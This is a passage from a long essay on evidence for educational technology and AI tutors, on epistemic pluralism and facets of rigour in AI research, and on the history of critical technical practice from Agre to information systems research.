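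The Sierra Leone trial supports this. The tutor's effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. If the relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a pupil one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. Peru's schools fit the same pattern, since teachers with weak digital skills got little out of the laptops.

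Other evidence fits less well. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in the effect between stronger and weaker pupils, although they could rule out only large differences. They also cite a trial in which human tutors received suggestions from a language model while they worked. The students of the least experienced tutors gained the most. England's app was most useful when human tracers were overwhelmed, so it made up for a lack of capacity at least as much as it amplified existing capacity. A driverless car does not depend on its passenger's driving skill.

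Toyama's thesis therefore seems most accurate for tools that people have to use well, such as laptops, and less accurate for technologies that take over a task. This agrees with Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule, because a technology that does more of what solves the problem leaves less to its users. Even these technologies need an institution to deliver them. A vaccine requires no skill from the patient, but someone has to keep it cold and bring it to the village.

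### Collected failures and collected successes

If 30 of 100 new school technologies helped pupils, a critic could write accurately about 20 of the failures and an advocate about 20 of the successes, and readers of either account would be badly wrong about how often such technologies help. Similarly, a critic of contact tracing can cite Australia and leave out England. A critic of AI tutors can cite the trial at one university, while an enthusiast can cite the trial at nineteen universities.

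People can also choose which result to emphasise from a single study. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy, chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in the Tennessee trial. That figure estimates the effect of a full year of active participation. The lower figures of 0.06 to 0.08 are averages over everyone assigned to the programme, including pupils who had left remedial classes because they had improved. Both estimates are legitimate, but neither measures what the AI tutor added to Khan Academy.

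Low use creates another kind of selection. Oreopoulos and Low refer to the "5 percent problem", in which a learning platform's best results often come from the small minority of students who choose to use it heavily and who might have done well anyway. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a different study, in which pupils used an AI tutor so little that the researchers could not test it properly. Although the lack of use is a finding, such a study can easily be left out of debates about whether tutors work.

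Registering a trial in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering outcome afterwards. The trials in Sierra Leone, in Tennessee and at the 19 universities were all registered in advance. Google has promised to publish reports from further trials in several countries. Readers will be able to check the public registry against those reports to see whether any trial is missing.

### What a product reveals about a habit

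A trial of a product estimates the product's effects, so it can show the outcome of at most one decision to adopt a product. To learn about techno-solutionism, researchers also need to know how people made that decision.

The four cases show that a remedy's results don't always match the quality of the reasoning behind it. England's app seems to have saved lives, whatever the reasoning behind it. Khanmigo addressed a problem that researchers understood well, that individual tutoring works but costs too much, yet most pupils hardly used it. In Sierra Leone, Google had a product and was looking for evidence that it helped, an approach that critics distrust, but teachers then built lessons around it and pupils learned more. Google and Fab AI cite the teachers' role when they insist that their programme was "not a technological fix".

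These examples refute the claim that solutionism always fails, but critics could still be right that it makes failure more likely. Testing that would require a large sample of decisions, including ones that attracted no publicity. Researchers would have to judge from the records whether each decision was solutionist before looking up how the technology had turned out.

Anyone judging a technical remedy would also need to know what else the money could have bought. The trial of laptops in Peru compared them only with carrying on as before, not with other uses of a school budget. Without such comparisons, a good remedy can also look weak. The Tennessee programme had a small effect, but it cost about $15 a pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly four times the Tennessee effect, but often costs several thousand dollars a pupil.

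## Pluralism and rigour

The Tennessee trial showed that most pupils seldom wrote to their AI tutor, but researchers cannot learn why from a count of messages. Perhaps the pupils found its questions tiresome, or did not know what to ask it. Researchers might find out by sitting with the pupils and talking to them. Some critics want machine learning researchers to do more work of this kind, and some also want them to judge it by its own standards, whether or not it leads to a better score. Both groups are asking for epistemic pluralism, the acceptance of several methods or standards of knowledge within one field. This raises the worry that the field would have to accept weaker work. That depends on how much pluralism the critics want and on what makes research rigorous.

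### Three strengths of pluralism

The mildest pluralists add methods but keep a single standard of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes Ian Hacking's distinction between how scientists find things out and how they justify their findings. A field can allow any number of ways of finding things out and still insist on one form of justification. Suppose interviews suggest that some pupils leave school to look after younger siblings. Mild pluralists would add the number of siblings to their dropout model and check whether it predicted better on held-out records. This is not relativism, since every explanation must pass the same test. But a correct explanation could fail that test. If caring for siblings makes pupils miss school, the model may already have picked up the effect from their absences, in which case adding the number of siblings would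 not improve its predictions.

Stronger pluralists judge each method by standards that suit its question. A held-out test can assess a forecast of which pupils will leave school, but not an account of what leaving meant to one of them. That account should, for example, fit everything the pupil said and not only the most quotable part. The standards depend on the question, not on who asks it, so a sloppy interview study is bad whoever reads it. Relativists cannot make that judgment, because they think no standard is better than another.

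Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, is a leading defender of this position. In a review of Chang's book *Is Water H₂O?*, Gordin quotes Chang's slogan, "Many things go", which Chang contrasts with Paul Feyerabend's "Anything goes". Chang's *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (2024) develops the view through Feyerabend's quarrel with Thomas Kuhn in the early 1960s. Kuhn thought scientists made progress by committing to one framework, or paradigm, and working on its detailed puzzles until some proved impossible to solve. Feyerabend replied that people may notice a theory's failures only when they are working on a rival. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. He argued that the thermodynamics of the time would not have revealed it as a problem, and that physicists needed the rival theory that matter consists of moving molecules,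 which gave them predictions to test.

Chang thinks the two positions are compatible. A group of researchers can hold strictly to its own methods as long as it doesn't suppress groups that use others, an arrangement he calls tolerant pluralism. For a long time, for example, some physicists treated light as particles and others as waves. Each side was convinced it was right, and both produced a good deal of knowledge. Chang prefers interactive pluralism, in which groups also compete, borrow from each other and sometimes combine their work. Einstein's special theory of relativity, for example, came out of a conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

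Benchmark research looks much like the single-minded puzzle-solving that Kuhn described, and Chang's argument doesn't require researchers to be less single-minded. He writes that such a community needs "protection and autonomy, not dominance over a whole field of science". He offers less guidance on how to share scarce resources, which he leaves to the imperfect but reasonable methods of a democracy. A conference with room for a fixed number of papers still has to choose between an interview study and a new algorithm, and it can't make that choice on the basis of tolerance alone.

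Longino's case for pluralism rests more on the complexity of the world, which she thinks may need several accounts that never merge into one. Pluralists often compare such accounts to maps. A bus map and a soil map of the same county can both be accurate, though a bus map that puts a stop in the wrong place is still wrong. The comparison helps less when two models contradict each other about the same feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such contradictions as a harder and unresolved problem. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, praises other parts of Longino's work but finds her favourite version of pluralism "unclear and unmotivated".

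Philosophers also disagree about how far pluralists have escaped relativism. In a doctoral thesis, Ross (2025) argues that neither Longino nor Chang firmly separates pluralism from relativism. One difficulty is that many relativists accept that people can judge work by the standards of its own context, which is close to what pluralists believe. Chang, in *Relativism, Perspectivism and Pluralism*, agrees that the views converge here, but says that pluralists want a field to have several systems of practice that interact, whereas relativists mostly point out that several exist. Pluralists can still reject the crude relativism that critics usually have in mind, because they can say that a held-out test is better than 30 interviews for estimating how many pupils will leave.

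The most demanding pluralists recognise whole systems of knowledge outside academic science, with their own authorities and tests of validity. Feyerabend, for example, admired the Chinese government for giving traditional medicine equal standing with Western medicine. Today, pluralists often cite Indigenous knowledge. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a position paper that Jason Edward Lewis edited after two workshops in Hawaii, recommends that designers start from the knowledge and protocols of a particular community and respect its control over its own data. A community may hold that knowledge is sound only if the right person taught it, or that outsiders should not have it at all. Keeping knowledge from outsiders conflicts with the open data that Donoho considers essential to machine learning's success.

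People who use different knowledge systems can still share some tests. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided a canoe from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. He had learned navigation in a tradition with its own rules about teaching, but anyone could see that the canoe arrived. Similarly, a clinical trial is relevant to the claim that a plant cures malaria, whoever makes it. People can therefore recognise a knowledge system without believing everything its members say, though this requires accepting that those members may decide what counts as knowledge for their own purposes. Where the systems have no test in common, this position comes close to relativism, because neither side can show the other that it is wrong.

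### Six facets of rigour

AI researchers usually take rigour to mean the correct use of mathematical, statistical or computational methods. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, count this as only one of six facets. They work at Microsoft Research, the AI company Hugging Face and several universities, and their complaint is that the narrow idea of rigour lets poorly founded work pass as sound. This table gives a failure of each kind, based on their examples:

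| Facet | What researchers should state and justify | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The background knowledge they rely on | Predicting criminality from photographs, which assumes that character shows in the face |
| Normative | The norms and values that shaped the work | Replacing the people in a study with AI "personas" to save time, when the study was meant to give real people a say |
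| Conceptual | What their concepts mean | Measuring "hallucination" without saying whether it means nonsense, factual errors or content missing from the source |
| Methodological | The methods and why they are suitable | Ranking models on a benchmark with many wrong labels |
| Reporting | Which findings they present, and in what form | Giving one average when another would reverse the ranking |
| Interpretative | What they infer from the findings | Concluding from a score on textbook algebra that a system reasons like an expert mathematician |

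The failure of reporting is easy to miss because every number in the paper can be correct. Olteanu and colleagues illustrate it with recommender systems, but it can also happen with schools. In an invented example, one school has 900 pupils and ten others have 10 each. Model A is right about 90% of pupils in the large school and 50% in the small ones, while model B is right about 80% everywhere. A's accuracy is 86% when averaged over pupils but 54% when averaged over schools, while B's is 80% either way. A state official who wants to identify as many leavers as possible might prefer the average over pupils, and the head of a small school would want the average over schools.

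The algebra example shows that a bad inference can have a true conclusion. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but a textbook score is still not good evidence of it.

A mistake in one facet can spoil the others. If researchers never decide what "at risk" means, they cannot choose a good way to measure it, however carefully they run the test. Olteanu and colleagues also answer the objection that this is just validity under another name. They reply that researchers can measure a concept exactly as they defined it and still have chosen a definition that others have good reason to reject.

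For each facet, Olteanu and colleagues ask whether researchers stated their choice and whether it was appropriate. A reviewer can easily check the first, but the second requires judgement, and the paper deliberately supplies no fixed criteria for it. A mild pluralist and a defender of Indigenous knowledge systems could both endorse all six facets and still disagree about which background knowledge is appropriate, so the facets do not settle how much pluralism a field should accept. They do show that a broader idea of rigour need not be less demanding, because even a paper with no interviews has to meet all six, which for many benchmark papers would be harder than meeting reviewers' current requirements.

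### Performance in place of understanding

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, the Google DeepMind mathematician who answered the Fields medallists, divides rigour into three parts. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms such as "intelligence", epistemic rigour turns results into scientific understanding, and operational rigour is the testing and monitoring that make a system perform reliably. Olteanu and colleagues instead use "epistemic" to mean the soundness of the background knowledge that a project starts from.

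Nguyen's main claim is that modern AI has much more operational rigour than other kinds of rigour. Aircraft engineers also test their products thoroughly, but they can use theory to predict how a wing should behave. AI developers often have no such theory, so for Nguyen operational rigour "substitutes for" prior understanding. Performance has also tended to improve predictably as models and their training data grow, so developers have had less reason to find out why their methods work.

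This describes the field more fairly than the complaint that it lacks rigour. It also explains why benchmarks matter so much, since developers use them to assess systems whose behaviour they cannot deduce. Nguyen accepts that benchmarks often assess systems badly. A well-known study found that image classifiers recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach, so a good score on ordinary photographs of cows had partly measured the ability to recognise grass.

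Nguyen has no counterpart to normative rigour. Suppose a dropout model has clear definitions, a mechanism that researchers understand and ten years of reliable predictions, and schools use its flags to steer pupils out of difficult courses. It would do well on all three of Nguyen's criteria, but Olteanu and colleagues would still ask what values led people to build it. They concentrate on research and its claims, however, and say less than Nguyen about keeping a system reliable once people depend on it.

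Nguyen also writes that several explanations may fit a neural network's behaviour, and that researchers often think of them only after seeing the behaviour. Technical researchers more often associate this problem with interviews. Interpretive researchers have faced it for much longer and have developed ways of dealing with it.

### Checking an interpretation

Olteanu and colleagues adopt a test from the literature on qualitative research. They ask whether an interpretation stands up when someone else examines it against the same evidence, not whether that person would have reached it independently. Two sociologists who read the same interviews may therefore reach different conclusions and both meet the test, though technical researchers sometimes take such disagreement as proof that anything can pass.

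The best-known criteria come from *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985) by Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, whose chart of research paradigms Malik and Malik adapted. Its four criteria correspond roughly to validity, generalisation, reliability and objectivity in quantitative research. Credibility means that the account fits what the participants said and did. Researchers can improve it by spending a long time in the school, comparing interviews with other evidence, and showing participants a draft (member checking). Transferability requires researchers to describe the school and its pupils in enough detail for readers elsewhere to judge whether the findings apply there. Dependability requires a record of how the study changed. A study is confirmable if an outsider can trace each conclusion back to the notes and transcripts.

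In 1999, Heinz Klein and Michael Myers published seven principles for interpretive studies of information systems. Several concern the researcher's part in producing the evidence. For example, pupils may say one thing to a former teacher and another to a stranger, so the researcher should explain how the conversations came about. She should also be ready to give up her initial ideas, look for conflicting accounts of the same events, and consider whether participants have reasons to mislead her or themselves. Klein and Myers did not intend the principles as a mechanical checklist.

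Searching for disconfirming cases is the check most like a scientific test. Suppose a researcher thinks that pupils leave school when no adult there knows them well. She should then look for pupils who left even though a teacher knew them well, and for pupils who stayed even though no adult at school did. If she finds any, she has to revise the explanation or state where it fails.

This check is vulnerable to overfitting. A researcher with 20 interviews can keep revising her explanation until it fits all 20, just as a flexible model can fit every record it was trained on. As in machine learning, she needs to test the explanation on data that played no part in forming it, either new interviews or some of the original ones that she set aside unread. Interpretive researchers could adopt this practice without giving up anything they value.

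Member checking raises the question of who has the final say. In *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025) draw on the experiences of two of them, both trans women, to argue that people should be able to govern how they know themselves and how others know them. They want researchers to begin with the words a community uses about itself. This could change the findings of a school study. If a pupil says the school pushed her out and the researcher records that she "withdrew", he has decided whether she left by choice, one of the study's main questions, before starting the analysis.

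A pupil knows much better how leaving felt than why the head teacher suspended her. The head may take part in the study too, and reject an accurate account of the suspensions. A researcher should therefore report and weigh a participant's objection without always accepting it. Ajmani and colleagues allow for this, since they offer their approach as one tool among several and do not claim it is best for every project.

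Like Olteanu and colleagues, they expect researchers to examine their own position. A common way to do this is a positionality statement, a short passage in which researchers describe the background, beliefs or experience that may have shaped their work. This is an attempt to apply Haraway's thesis that all knowledge comes from some position. For example, "One of us taught at this school for six years" is useful because readers can learn from it that the interviewer knew the school well and that pupils may have been careful about what they told her.

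### What each choice gives up

In *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020), the data scientist Momin Malik describes what researchers lose through four choices they make, often without noticing, when they build a predictive model. They choose to use numbers, to use a probability model, to predict instead of explaining, and to evaluate the model by cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide their records into parts, hold back each part in turn for testing, and average the errors. A problem with an early choice affects everything after it, so a better test cannot make up for a poor measurement.

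When researchers choose numbers, they give up the meaning that events have for the people involved. Malik borrows an example from the qualitative researcher Michael Quinn Patton, whose granddaughter's hospital records included her name and her weight, height and reflexes at birth, but not why her parents had chosen the name or what her arrival meant to the family. Researchers who use numbers must also rely on proxies, such as on-time graduation for success at school.

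Researchers who use a probability model treat the world as separate things with fixed properties, and describe each one by what is typical of others like it, as Wisconsin's scores did. Malik points out that researchers could use other kinds of mathematics. For example, they could simulate a group of friends to study how one pupil's decision to leave school affects the rest.

Researchers who choose prediction over explanation, as Vapnik did, get a model that imitates the world without identifying how it works. Such a model may fail when people react to it or when circumstances change.

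Cross-validation can then make the model look better than it is, because pupils in the same school have a lot in common. Suppose that 10% of pupils leave early in half of a state's schools and 50% in the other half, and that nothing else predicts leaving. If researchers divide the pupils at random, every school appears in both the training and the test records, so the model can learn each school's rate. Its average squared error in a school where a share *p* of pupils leave is *p*(1 − *p*):

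½ × (0.1 × 0.9) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

In a school it has never seen, the model can only predict the average rate of 30%, and its expected error is

0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The random split hides a difference of 0.04, which is exactly the variance of the rates between schools. Researchers can avoid the mistake by holding back whole schools from training, but they need to do this only if they want to use the model in new schools. The right test therefore depends on what they intend to claim.

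Malik thinks machine learning with cross-validation is very likely the right choice for trying out a system that sorts cases into agreed categories. He recommends interviews or observation for studying meaning, statistics for studying the process behind the data, and experiments for stronger evidence that a result will hold elsewhere. He does not conclude that machine learning is inferior. The losses he describes come from using it alone, and researchers can avoid many of them by combining methods. He admits that this is difficult, because each method can take a lifetime to master and experts in different methods may see the world very differently.

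His hierarchy follows only the path that leads to machine learning, so it is not a full comparison. Interviews also have limits, since a few dozen of them cannot show how common an experience is, and people usually describe what happened after they know how it ended.

### Two studies of early leavers

Two teams could study pupils in the same state who leave school early, one using a benchmark and the other using interviews. Either team could do its work well or badly.

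A careless benchmark team downloads the state's records and accepts their "dropout" labels without question. It divides the pupils at random, tries 50 models and publishes the best score. It doesn't notice that the library records leak the outcome. It concludes that schools can now prevent dropout by improving attendance.

A rigorous team first finds out how the state decides that a pupil has dropped out, and repeats the analysis with a different rule for pupils who disappear from the records. It removes leakage, holds back whole schools and the most recent year for testing, and compares its model with a simple one that uses only facts about the school. It reports its uncertainty, gives separate results for each type of school, and claims only that the model ranks pupils usefully in schools like these. The careless team will probably score higher, so a leaderboard would rank the worse study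 first.

A careless interviewer asks a head teacher to suggest former pupils, then asks 12 of them whether lessons were boring. Most say yes. She quotes the liveliest answers and concludes that boredom drives pupils out of the state's schools. Her study is easy to read because all 12 seem to tell the same story.

A rigorous interviewer draws 30 names at random from several schools' lists of pupils who left, and reports how many she could not find or persuade to take part. She asks them to describe their last year at school before she raises any explanation of her own. She also interviews pupils with similar records who stayed, because if they were just as bored, boredom cannot explain why only some pupils left. She looks for cases that don't fit her explanation, shows participants her draft, and keeps some transcripts unread until she has an explanation to test. She describes how pupils came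 to leave and does not estimate how many left for each reason.

The interviews could show that some of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Suppose 6 of the 30 "dropouts" say they moved to another state and finished school there, and can produce their diplomas. With a random sample of that size, the true share of such mistakes could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. Even at 8%, the model would have been trained on thousands of wrong labels in a large state, which a held-out test cannot reveal. The interviewer might also learn that some schools send troublesome pupils home and record them as absent. The model's predictions could still be accurate, but anyone who had read absence as a sign that a pupil lacked interest would have to reconsider.

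The records could also contradict the interviewer's conclusions. Several leavers might say that everything was fine until they changed schools at fifteen, even though their attendance had been falling since they were twelve. If pupils who changed schools left no more often than similar pupils who did not, the interviewer would have to drop the move as a general explanation, though it might still have mattered to some pupils. The model can also help her decide whom to talk to next. Pupils who graduated despite a very high predicted risk, or left despite a very low one, are the most likely to know something that the records leave out.

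The two teams can contradict each other on questions about labels, dates and causes, which are the questions a school most needs to get right. But neither study can refute everything in the other, because test scores cannot show that a pupil was wrong to feel humiliated, nor can interviews disprove a correctly calculated error rate.

In *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology* (2025), the education researcher Rebecca Eynon and the computer scientist Nabeel Gillani return to a study they had done with others, examining it from both computational and critical perspectives. The study covered more than 800,000 parents' reviews of American schools. With the help of a language model, the team found that the wording of reviews was related to a school's average test scores, which reflect race and income, but not to how much its pupils improved. Parents who relied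 on the reviews could therefore end up choosing schools for their intake rather than their teaching. This would have been hard to discover by reading a sample of reviews.

Eynon and Gillani also criticise the study. It measured a school's quality by progress on standardised tests, partly because some team members considered this valid and partly because policy makers already used it. It also assumed that parents should choose between schools, which many education researchers dispute. These criticisms don't call the correlation into question, but they limit what anyone can conclude from it about good schools, which is how the interpretive facet of rigour is supposed to work.

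### Objections

Pluralists should admit that when two methods have different standards, sometimes nobody can settle a disagreement between them. This happens less often than critics may suggest, because studies with different standards often depend on the same facts, as the two studies of early leavers do. Sharing a standard does not guarantee agreement, since two teams that both trust held-out tests can still disagree about which average to report.

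Disagreement can still be unpleasant and slow. Ross found that when biologists combined Darwin's theory with genetics, between about 1920 and 1950, researchers with different approaches met each other with friction and conflict rather than tolerance. Biologists nevertheless regard the result as one of their subject's great achievements. Chang's tolerant pluralism may therefore be a better account of how scientists ought to behave than of how they do, but a field can apparently survive such conflict.

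Broader criteria could also give reviewers more excuses to reject good papers. Suppose that a reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly faulting a sound paper on any one facet, that these mistakes are independent, and that one fault is enough for rejection. With one facet, the reviewer rejects 10% of sound papers. With six, the share is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

Real mistakes would overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but the danger is serious at conferences where authors already complain that reviewing is arbitrary. Editors could reduce it by not treating every facet as grounds for rejection. They could require a reviewer to name the claim that a fault undermines, and let the author withdraw or narrow that claim. Reviewers already apply unstated criteria, as when they dismissed the networking researchers' papers as irrelevant, and authors can answer objections more easily when they are stated. Olteanu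 and colleagues offer their facets as a basis for discussion and have not tested whether reviewers who use them agree, so nobody yet knows whether the facets would make reviewing fairer.

Disclosure may become a ritual. A researcher can write that her background shaped her work without saying how, and readers learn nothing. The positionality statement in *Rigor in AI* is better because it describes the trends in AI research that worried its authors and lists their disciplines. But it doesn't mention that four of the ten work for Microsoft, which sells AI products, although the paper's first page lists their affiliations. A useful rule would be to include only facts that could have affected a particular decision, and to name the decision.

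Compulsory statements could also do harm. Ajmani and colleagues argue that people should be able to speak about themselves without being attacked for it, and two of them chose to write about their experiences as trans women. A conference that required such disclosures would remove that choice and might expose some authors to the prejudice the requirement was meant to reduce.

The last difficulty is speed. A good interview study may take two years, by which time the AI system people discussed has been replaced. This is a strong objection to slow studies of a particular product's features, but it matters much less for studies of the people and institutions around the product. Findings about why schools ignore warning flags, or why pupils don't ask for help, will probably apply to next year's system as well. Benchmarks also go out of date, once most models score near the top.

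Some researchers hope to save time by interviewing AI personas instead of people. This might help them try out their questions, but it could not have revealed that six former pupils on a list of dropouts had diplomas, because a persona has no life outside the data.

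## What happened when technical fields took up other methods

Several fields that build or study computer systems have tried to include interpretive and critical research. Their histories are the closest thing to evidence on whether accepting more kinds of research makes a field less rigorous. However, most of the records show only what editors and reviewers accepted. A journal may publish more interview studies because the studies have improved, because its editors have changed, or because it has lowered its standards, and counting papers doesn't show which.

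### Agre and the word "plan"

Philip Agre, who finished a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988, tried to reform AI from the inside. He reflected on the attempt after moving into social science (Agre, 1997). AI researchers at the time mostly wrote their programs' rules by hand. Agre objected to how they used everyday words for what the programs did.

Agre's main example is "plan". Inside a program, a plan was a list of steps that the machine worked out in advance and then carried out. But researchers also used the word for whatever gives human behaviour its order. Agre traces this double use to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), a book by three psychologists who defined a plan so broadly that almost any orderly activity involved one. Anyone who objected that people rarely work out their mornings step by step therefore seemed to be denying that mornings have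 any order. Researchers could defend the claim that people store and execute lists of steps, which might well be false, by falling back on the hard-to-deny claim that behaviour has structure.

Agre thinks the vagueness helped researchers by letting them apply one technique to storytelling, medicine and shopping, but also made alternatives almost impossible to imagine. He does not accuse anyone of deceit.

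*Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* (Blackwell, 2025) explains why programming makes this so easy. The names that programmers give to functions and variables do not affect how a compiled program behaves, so a procedure called UNDERSTAND would do the same thing if it were called G0034. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott recommended this same name change as a cure for self-deception. The field therefore had some internal critics before Agre, although he says it had little tradition of examining its own concepts. Today's benchmarks with names like "reasoning" raise the same problem.

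Agre came to his criticism because he could not find an original thesis topic. Every idea he had about how a machine might learn a concept led back to mathematics that others had already worked out. He also found that he could read philosophy and social theory only as specifications for a machine. So he began to fill a notebook with episodes from his own life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed up. Once he had named a type of small recurring trouble, he noticed it in other activities too. Agre says that writing out an episode in full kept raising questions he had not been asking, which would answer the objection that he found only what he was looking for.

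The notebooks convinced him that everyday activity consists mostly of dealing with familiar surroundings, and much less of solving problems in one's head. He found words for this in the writings of the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, once he stopped translating their ideas into mechanisms.

### Two programs

AI researchers expected a dissertation to include a working program, and Agre wrote one called RA that moved toy blocks, a standard test problem. To build a tower with block A on B and B on C, a conventional planner would list two moves, B onto C and then A onto B, and carry them out. If someone knocks B onto the table after the first move, a planner that doesn't check will put A on B and leave C out of the tower. RA reasoned about its situation afresh at each moment instead of following a list, so it could detect the change and put B back. But a program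 that improvises without ever looking ahead may put A on B first and then have to undo the move.

Agre's fellow student David Chapman wrote most of a more ambitious program, Pengi, which played a video game about a penguin that dodges bees and kicks blocks of ice at them. Pengi kept track of things by their part in the action, such as "the bee that is chasing the penguin", whereas a conventional program would have given each bee its own symbol. Masis (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, calls Pengi's method deictic representation. Words such as "this" and "here" work the same way, because what they refer to depends on the speaker's situation.

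Agre does not call either program a failure. He thinks both introduced methods that may have lasting value, and he leaves others to judge whether his reform had any effect. But neither program was the clean alternative he had hoped for, because both had an overhead view of their worlds. RA's blocks were labeled with their names, so it never had to tell them apart. Pengi had no body in a particular place, so anything on the screen might matter at any time, and it had to keep shifting its attention.

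He concluded that reformers face four obstacles. They have to notice the assumptions behind existing methods, and then turn a different intuition into a technique that works. Their colleagues may then describe the technique as a version of something old. Finally, any real system needs many techniques, so reformers have to borrow conventional ones, which tend to pull the new one back towards the old way of thinking.

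He eventually recommended a critical technical practice. Researchers would continue to build systems, but when one kept failing, they would ask whether the failure pointed to a mistaken idea about people or the world. If so, they would revise the idea and build again.

### Did the reform cost anything?

Agre's colleagues told him that if his ideas were better, he should use them to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He thought this demand was wrong for several reasons. A field that publishes only new systems will lose many valuable criticisms. AI researchers also switched between science and engineering as it suited them, making factual claims about knowledge and learning but accepting criticism only of how well a program performed. And objections that had to be expressed in the field's existing vocabulary would no longer look like objections.

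His own experience partly supports his colleagues, however. He found the bird's-eye view hidden in his work by building RA and Pengi and thinking about where they ran into trouble, after missing it through years of reading phenomenology. He still believed that nothing could replace the daily work of getting things to run.

Other researchers took up the technical side of the project. They cited the Pengi paper often, and by 1997 programs that respond to their surroundings without detailed plans were an established line of AI research. Agre gives himself only part of the credit, because Rodney Brooks at MIT and others had been working on similar problems and the American military had become interested in robots that could act on their own on a battlefield. The philosophical side had much less influence. Masis argues that it could never have produced a working AI in Heidegger's sense, because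 turning Heidegger's account of open-ended human existence into a mechanism changes it into something else.

Agre himself suffered most of the harm. For a time almost nobody could understand him, and he admits that he caused ill will by pressing Heidegger on people who did not want to hear about him. There is no sign that the field's technical work became less careful, but then few people in it changed how they worked. The episode shows that a dissident could get others in the field to consider new techniques. It provides little evidence about whether critical reflection improves research, because nobody compared research groups that practised this kind of criticism with groups that did not.

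### Makers and critics

Blackwell worked as an AI engineer while Agre was at MIT and is now a professor of interdisciplinary design in Cambridge's computer science department. He reports that researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have widely adopted Agre's idea, but he concedes that "we may not have reformed AI research."

Blackwell thinks the divide between makers and critics in universities is deeper than the familiar one between the sciences and the humanities. Makers learn by trying to get something to work, and critics by observing and analysing what others have made. Agre thought that a critical technical practice would require people to do both kinds of work, but Blackwell suspects that hoping to do both at once may be unrealistic. The alternative is for makers and critics to collaborate, though he warns that one side can end up merely serving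 the other, for example if engineers hired an ethnographer only to make a finished product more acceptable to its users.

If Blackwell is right, teaching machine learning researchers to conduct interviews would not close the main divide. A statistician and an interviewer who each write a report on a school warning system are both critics in his sense, and they may have more in common with each other than with the programmer who has to get the system's scores to schools on time every autumn.

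His essay is a personal reflection without data, and some people do cross this divide. Kapoor and Narayanan criticised studies of civil war by rebuilding the models, and the team that replicated ImageNet had to build its own test set. Both groups accepted the original researchers' standard, accuracy on properly separated data. Agre rejected his colleagues' standard and had a much harder time. This suggests a narrower version of Blackwell's thesis, that makers readily listen to critics who use their tests but seldom to those who question them.

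Blackwell also distinguishes two strategies within AI, one that describes the world in explicit symbols and one that reacts to streams of data without them. He counts Brooks as an advocate of the reactive strategy, along with Breiman, who defended models that predict without explaining. On this view, the reactive strategy that Agre preferred has since done very well, although Pengi was built by hand and did not learn from data. Machine learning researchers could abandon explicit plans without adopting the self-criticism that had led Agre to abandon them.

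### Information systems

Information systems is the study of how organisations adopt and use computers, and most of its researchers work in business schools. In a 1991 paper, Wanda Orlikowski and Jack Baroudi classified 155 articles from four of the field's leading outlets, published between 1983 and 1988, by research approach. They found that 150 (96.8%) were positivist and five (3.2%) were interpretive. They found no examples of critical research, which tries to expose and change unequal relations of power.

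Their broad definition of positivism covered studies that tested hypotheses or measured variables, but also plain descriptions of events that researchers presented as fact. Some of the 150 articles may therefore have been counted as positivist only by default.

A later count by WenShin Chen and Rudy Hirschheim, published in 2004, covered 1,893 articles from eight outlets between 1991 and 2001. Positivist work still made up 81% of the empirical research. The non-positivist share had grown, but some of that growth may come from counting different journals, because Chen and Hirschheim found that American journals were more positivist than European ones. For example, if interpretive work always made up 3% of articles in American journals and 35% in European ones, a count of American journals alone would give 3%, and a later count drawn equally from both would give 19%.

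*Qualitative and Critical Research in Information Systems and Human-Computer Interaction* (Wynn and Hult, 2019) traces the change to European workplaces. In the 1970s Scandinavian trade unions wanted to know what computers would do to their members' jobs, and in Britain Enid Mumford was studying the same question. To answer it, researchers had to find out how people actually did their work by watching them and asking them about it. Managers had usually chosen the questions for earlier studies, and the unions added questions that managers had little reason to raise.

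In the United States, Lynne Markus's influential case study, *Power, Politics, and MIS Implementation* (1983), helped make such work acceptable. Markus examined a company whose divisional accountants resisted a new financial system. She argued that the system moved control of information from the divisions to head office, and that the accountants were defending their position. Other possible explanations were that they disliked change or that the system had technical faults.

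Six years later Allen Lee showed that her study met ordinary scientific standards, because the explanations made different predictions. If technical faults caused the resistance, it should have ended when the company corrected them, but it continued. If the cause lay in people's characters, an accountant who had supported the system at head office should have gone on supporting it after moving to a division, but one who made that move began to resist it.

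Lee's analysis showed that a case study without statistics could meet the positivist standard of rigour, because it could rule out rival explanations as an experiment is expected to. Klein and Myers's 1999 principles went further and gave reviewers separate criteria for interpretive work. Journals could accept Markus's paper on Lee's terms without being strongly pluralist, but to use Klein and Myers's principles they had to accept that different kinds of research may need different tests. MIS Quarterly, a leading American journal that had favoured positivist research, told authors in 1993 that it also welcomed interpretive studies, and it later published the principles.

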